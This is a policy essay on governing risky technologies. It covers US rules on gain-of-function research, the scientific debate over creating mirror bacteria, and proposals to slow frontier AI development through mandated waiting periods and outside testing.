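Governments and funders can also try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technology development. Screening DNA orders is one example. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, by July 2027 recipients of US federal research funds will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines prevention with better detection, attribution and response. An attacker has less reason to release a pathogen if the target country would find it quickly, contain it and work out who was responsible. Deterrence doesn't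 prevent laboratory accidents, but faster detection and response would help with those too.

### Lists and criteria

A rule has to define which research it covers. It can list particular pathogens or technologies, or it can set criteria based on what the work could enable, such as a virus that spreads more easily.

A researcher can check a list of organisms in minutes, and two people who check it will usually agree. But like a hazard list, it can't include something nobody has made yet, and an engineered organism's name may reveal little about what it can do. The 2017 bioengineering scan warned about biological controls that rely on taxonomy, the naming and grouping of organisms. Criteria cover new organisms immediately, but people have to judge whether an experiment meets them.

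Suppose 10 of 1,000 research proposals are dangerous. Screening with a list might send 50 proposals to reviewers and catch 6 of the dangerous ones, while screening with criteria might send 200 and catch 9. The criteria would require 50 extra reviews for each extra dangerous proposal found. Those reviews are worthwhile if a missed proposal could start a pandemic, but they would still delay many harmless projects.

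China's draft AI export controls are a recent example of a list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October draft names 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The list would control who possesses a technology more than what people do with it. The draft sensibly exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, since restricting it would achieve little.

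The commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims, but a list like this is an imprecise way to do that. A dangerous new technique that fitted none of the 23 entries could be exported freely until officials revised the list, while a harmless product that fitted one would need a licence. The ministry has at least covered the period before the final list takes effect by requiring exporters to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

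Regulators can combine the two approaches by listing the clear cases and using criteria for everything else. They can make the criteria easier to apply by publishing examples of projects that reviewers have approved or rejected, with the reasons.

### US rules on dangerous pathogen research

US policy on risky research has moved from lists towards criteria over 14 years. Much of the debate over this policy concerns gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new hosts. Scientists do this research to understand how pathogens may evolve and to prepare vaccines. The first federal policy on dual-use research followed a dispute over experiments that had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets.

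| Date | Step | What it covered or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First dual-use policy | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 named pathogens and toxins |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| December 2017 | End of the pause | Case-by-case review of work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous |
| May 2024 | Single combined policy | A longer list of pathogens, plus criteria for work that could increase pandemic potential |
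| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended "dangerous gain-of-function" research and ordered a new policy |
| July 2026 | New policy | Research on any biological agent that could have certain outcomes and serious consequences |

The 2024 policy hardly had a chance to work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and President Trump signed the executive order the day before. The order allowed 120 days to write a replacement, but the White House took more than 14 months.

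Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a new policy that shifts the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Projects that only might have such an outcome go to a new independent board, which should normally decide within 90 days.

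Researchers must state in writing whether their own proposals meet the definition, and the board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If the board audited the full 25% at random, it would still miss about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Anyone whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

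These penalties make clear definitions important, but several parts of the policy are unclear. The policy prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research, yet a footnote calls for weighing the research's medical benefits against the possible harm. One of the seven outcomes is "altering the host range" of a pathogen, which could include adapting a human virus to mice to test a vaccine. Such work might still be allowed, because the prohibition applies only if the possible consequences are also serious, but "serious" covers anything from overwhelmed hospitals to trade losses in an important farm product. The policy also gives two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

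People on both sides of the debate have noticed the vagueness. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight and thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

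The policy also leaves a gap in its coverage of AI in biology. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor the field instead. The prohibition applies once somebody plans to make the agent in a laboratory. This protects much harmless modelling, but a dangerous design could circulate before any federal reviewer sees it.

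The 120-day deadline passed on 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy among future changes and showed no implementation guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had said that projects the agency suspended in 2025 would stay on hold until it set its own requirements, so these temporary suspensions have now lasted well over a year.

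### Do the restrictions block useful work?

Many researchers believe they do. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a statement from the American microbiologists' society ASM, which warns that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research. Infectious disease experts make a similar case in Martonicz (2026), *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*

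The suspended projects are the best evidence for this view. According to the Chinese report, 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct link to making a pathogen more dangerous. A tuberculosis strain that resisted every drug would be a serious threat, so research on the disease should not be entirely exempt. But if most of the tuberculosis projects could not produce such a strain, about half of the suspensions did little to prevent a pandemic.

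SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that researchers object to a ban on looking for new viruses in wildlife because it conflicts with the network's purpose. The ban may prevent some accidental infections among field workers, but scientists may then not learn of a virus until people fall ill.

Supporters of the policy reply that the knowledge some experiments produce does not justify their danger. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomes the first explicit prohibition on research that could "significantly endanger American lives". The policy still permits the development of essential medical products and defences against biological weapons.

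The reply is strong for the small number of experiments that could start a pandemic, because people who never agreed to the risk would suffer most of the harm. It is weaker for research that may or may not meet the definition. The exception for medical products may not help a scientist whose basic research is years away from a product, and a laboratory that depends on federal grants might drop a useful project over a small chance of losing five years of funding. The government could answer much of this criticism without weakening the ban, by publishing clear examples and reviewing the suspended tuberculosis projects first.

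### Mirror life

Mirror life is a clear case of scientists trying to stop a technology before it exists. Many molecules of life can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists already make individual mirror molecules. These molecules cannot reproduce by themselves, and they are promising as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body.

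Scientists once saw mirror life as a safe technology. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how Ed Regis and George Church proposed in their book *Regenesis* that mirror organisms could work in industry without affecting other life or catching its infections. This separation would be dangerous if the organisms escaped, because ordinary life might have no way to stop them. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that scientists first warned against creating mirror life in 1992. The European Union, the United States and China still funded projects on it, some as recently as 2019. A complete database of past research would have contained the warning, but somebody would still have had to take it seriously.

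In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024). They argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that the risks are acceptable. Some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) first called the proposal a ban and then corrected it to a halt. The distinction is less clear than the correction suggests, since signatories used the word "ban" themselves in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*.

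#### The evidence and the dissent

Immune systems in people, animals and plants recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and may not recognise the mirror-image molecules of mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer* explains that even a bacterium without the usual toxins could then be extremely dangerous, because nothing would stop it growing inside its host. Outside the body, the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not affect it either. Some mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, so a lack of usable food would not necessarily stop them. High-security laboratories would reduce the chance of an escape but could not rule it out. Slides prepared for the National Academies by the group that issued the warning describe countermeasures as feasible but probably not enough to prevent widespread harm.

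These conclusions about mirror bacteria are inferred from chemistry, experiments on individual molecules and the behaviour of ordinary bacteria, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without first making one, which would create the danger.

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the inference is weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should work against mirror bacteria. Chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others, he says. He thinks drug-resistant pathogens are likely to be a much greater threat.

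Perrin's evidence is a good reason to doubt that every infected person would die, but it is less reassuring about crops and wildlife, which nobody could treat with antibiotics on a large enough scale. The potential benefits also matter. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has concentrated on the dangers, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes Japanese symposia where speakers discussed new drugs and materials such as mirror silk. But chemists can pursue many of these products with mirror molecules alone, and a living mirror organism would mainly make the work faster or cheaper. Even if Perrin were 90% likely to be right, a 10% chance of irreversible worldwide harm would be far too high to accept for that gain.

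#### How much time is left?

Experts who spoke to BBC Science Focus thought mirror life was 10 to 30 years away. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites an estimate that creating it within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Spread over ten years, that is about $380 million a year, which many governments and some companies could afford. These estimates could shrink if AI speeds up biology, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

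Much of the progress toward a mirror cell comes from research with other aims. Some biologists make mirror molecules for medicine, while others try to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts. Success in both fields would bring a mirror cell much closer.

Many scientists see a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the cell structure that builds proteins, as an important milestone, but they disagree about whether anyone should make one. It could simplify the manufacture of useful mirror molecules, but it would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, argues against drawing the line just before the final danger, because even a slight breach would then put the world at risk. He seems right, since an earlier line would rule out some useful research but leave time to respond if somebody crossed it.

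In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND researchers Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think that adaptive governance, which waits for signs of danger before tightening the rules, gives little protection because there are few reliable early signs. The first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. A mirror ribosome would be a visible sign if its makers announced it, but nobody knows how much time would then remain to tighten the rules. Adaptive pathways, which suit the Thames Estuary, are therefore a poor fit for mirror life.

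#### What scientists, funders and governments have decided

Scientists have agreed on a general principle but not on its exact limits. An article in Think Global Health describes a later joint statement in which researchers, funders and policymakers said that nobody should create mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks. The article argues that self-restraint will not be enough without lasting policy. Discussion has continued at meetings at the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and elsewhere.

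Several US funders have refused to support work aimed at creating mirror life. The US government followed in July 2026 with a policy prohibiting federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The prohibition, which appears in a footnote, does not apply to people who use private or foreign money, but institutions with federal life-science funding must report such work each year, whoever pays for it. The Chinese report on the policy noted that no government had passed a law against this research and that scientists disagreed about whether a ban was premature.

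Other proposals include a worldwide moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention, and limits on companies' sales of mirror DNA. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China, share risk assessments openly, and promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. A mirror bacterium would make a poor deterrent because it could devastate the country that released it, so such a promise would be less risky than it would normally be in an arms race.

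Some defensive work has begun, although no mirror organisms exist yet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes using light to detect them. Kalra and colleagues want countermeasures to remain a limited fallback. One reason for caution is that a large defence programme could look like preparation for building the organism and might lead people to think an escape would be manageable.

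### How the case differs from Asilomar

Scientists had stopped their own research before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than many had feared.

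The warnings about recombinant DNA at Asilomar and about mirror life both came from people who knew the science and stood to lose from restrictions. The biologists at Asilomar could start with the safer experiments and learn from the results. Scientists can study mirror molecules this way, but not a living mirror bacterium, because the first one might cause a catastrophe. Fewer companies and careers also depend on mirror life so far than depended on recombinant DNA then, so restricting it would be much less disruptive.

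The rules that followed Asilomar have lasted half a century, with many amendments. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes requirements for low-risk research. Scientists who accept a temporary rule should probably expect it to remain in force after the doubts that led to it are resolved.

### Slowing down AI

AI is much further along than mirror life. More than a billion people use it, so governments can't prevent its arrival, but they might still control how fast the most advanced models improve. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation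 in November.

Amodei's plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The waiting period addresses Collingridge's dilemma fairly directly, because it gives people time to learn what a model does before it helps build its successor.

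Anthropic has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and its competitors do not have to stop.

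A legal waiting period for every leading company would do more, though METR's measure of task length suggests a limit. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a complete stop of *d* days would reduce the task length at the end of the stop by a factor of

2^(*d*/110).

For the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, the factor is about 1.5 to 1.8, so models would handle tasks roughly 30–45% shorter than they otherwise would. The real effect would be smaller, since companies could continue their research with older models. But the wait would apply again to each much stronger model, so the delays could add up.

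The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. Sixty days would be enough time for outside testers to find some serious faults and for a company to repair a filter, but far too little to build the vaccine factories in the earlier biosecurity example.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation for their own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can afford tests and evaluators more easily than new competitors can. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also backed the September call, which could mean that the danger is serious or that they see an advantage in common rules. But a company's motives don't show whether a rule would work. Congress could reduce established companies' advantage by applying the rules only to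 the most powerful models and having the government pay for some of the testing.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. Developers in other countries would not have to obey American law, so two or three waits of 60 to 90 days could use up a six-month lead. This is a good reason to seek an international agreement, as the July letter did. A company could also try to avoid the "much stronger" criterion by building its next model through several modest upgrades, so the law would need to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

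### What evidence would justify lifting a restriction?

The 2014 US pause on funding for pathogen research ended once a review process was ready, and the 2025 suspensions will continue until agencies have issued guidance and set up their reviews. Neither condition requires evidence that the research has become safer. This is acceptable if reviewers can then separate the dangerous projects from the rest, but an administrative delay may hold up a harmless project for years.

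The most useful things reviewers can judge about a single project are whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether effective treatments exist for the pathogen, and how bad the worst plausible accident would be. Years without an accident under a ban are not evidence that the experiments are safe, because nobody was doing them.

The standard for mirror life has to be much higher. Scientists could test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for such work. But evidence about people alone would not be enough. Suppose studies gave 95% confidence that each of five groups (people, livestock, wild animals, crops and wild plants) could resist mirror bacteria. If the uncertainties were independent, the confidence that all five were safe would be only

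0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

The experiments would also have to cover many species and several kinds of bacteria, and critics of mirror life should help design them. Even consistent results would leave some doubt, because tests on molecules in a test tube can't show how a living organism would evolve.

Whoever imposes a restriction should write down what evidence would justify lifting it, and name someone independent to judge that evidence. Anthropic's pause on releases would be easier to check if the company stated what share of dangerous requests its filters must block, and let outsiders test whether they do. The company could then release a model to a small group first and tighten access if it saw misuse. NIH could let the lowest-risk suspended projects restart before it decides on the others. A gradual approach would not work for mirror bacteria, because the first ones to escape might be impossible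 to recapture.
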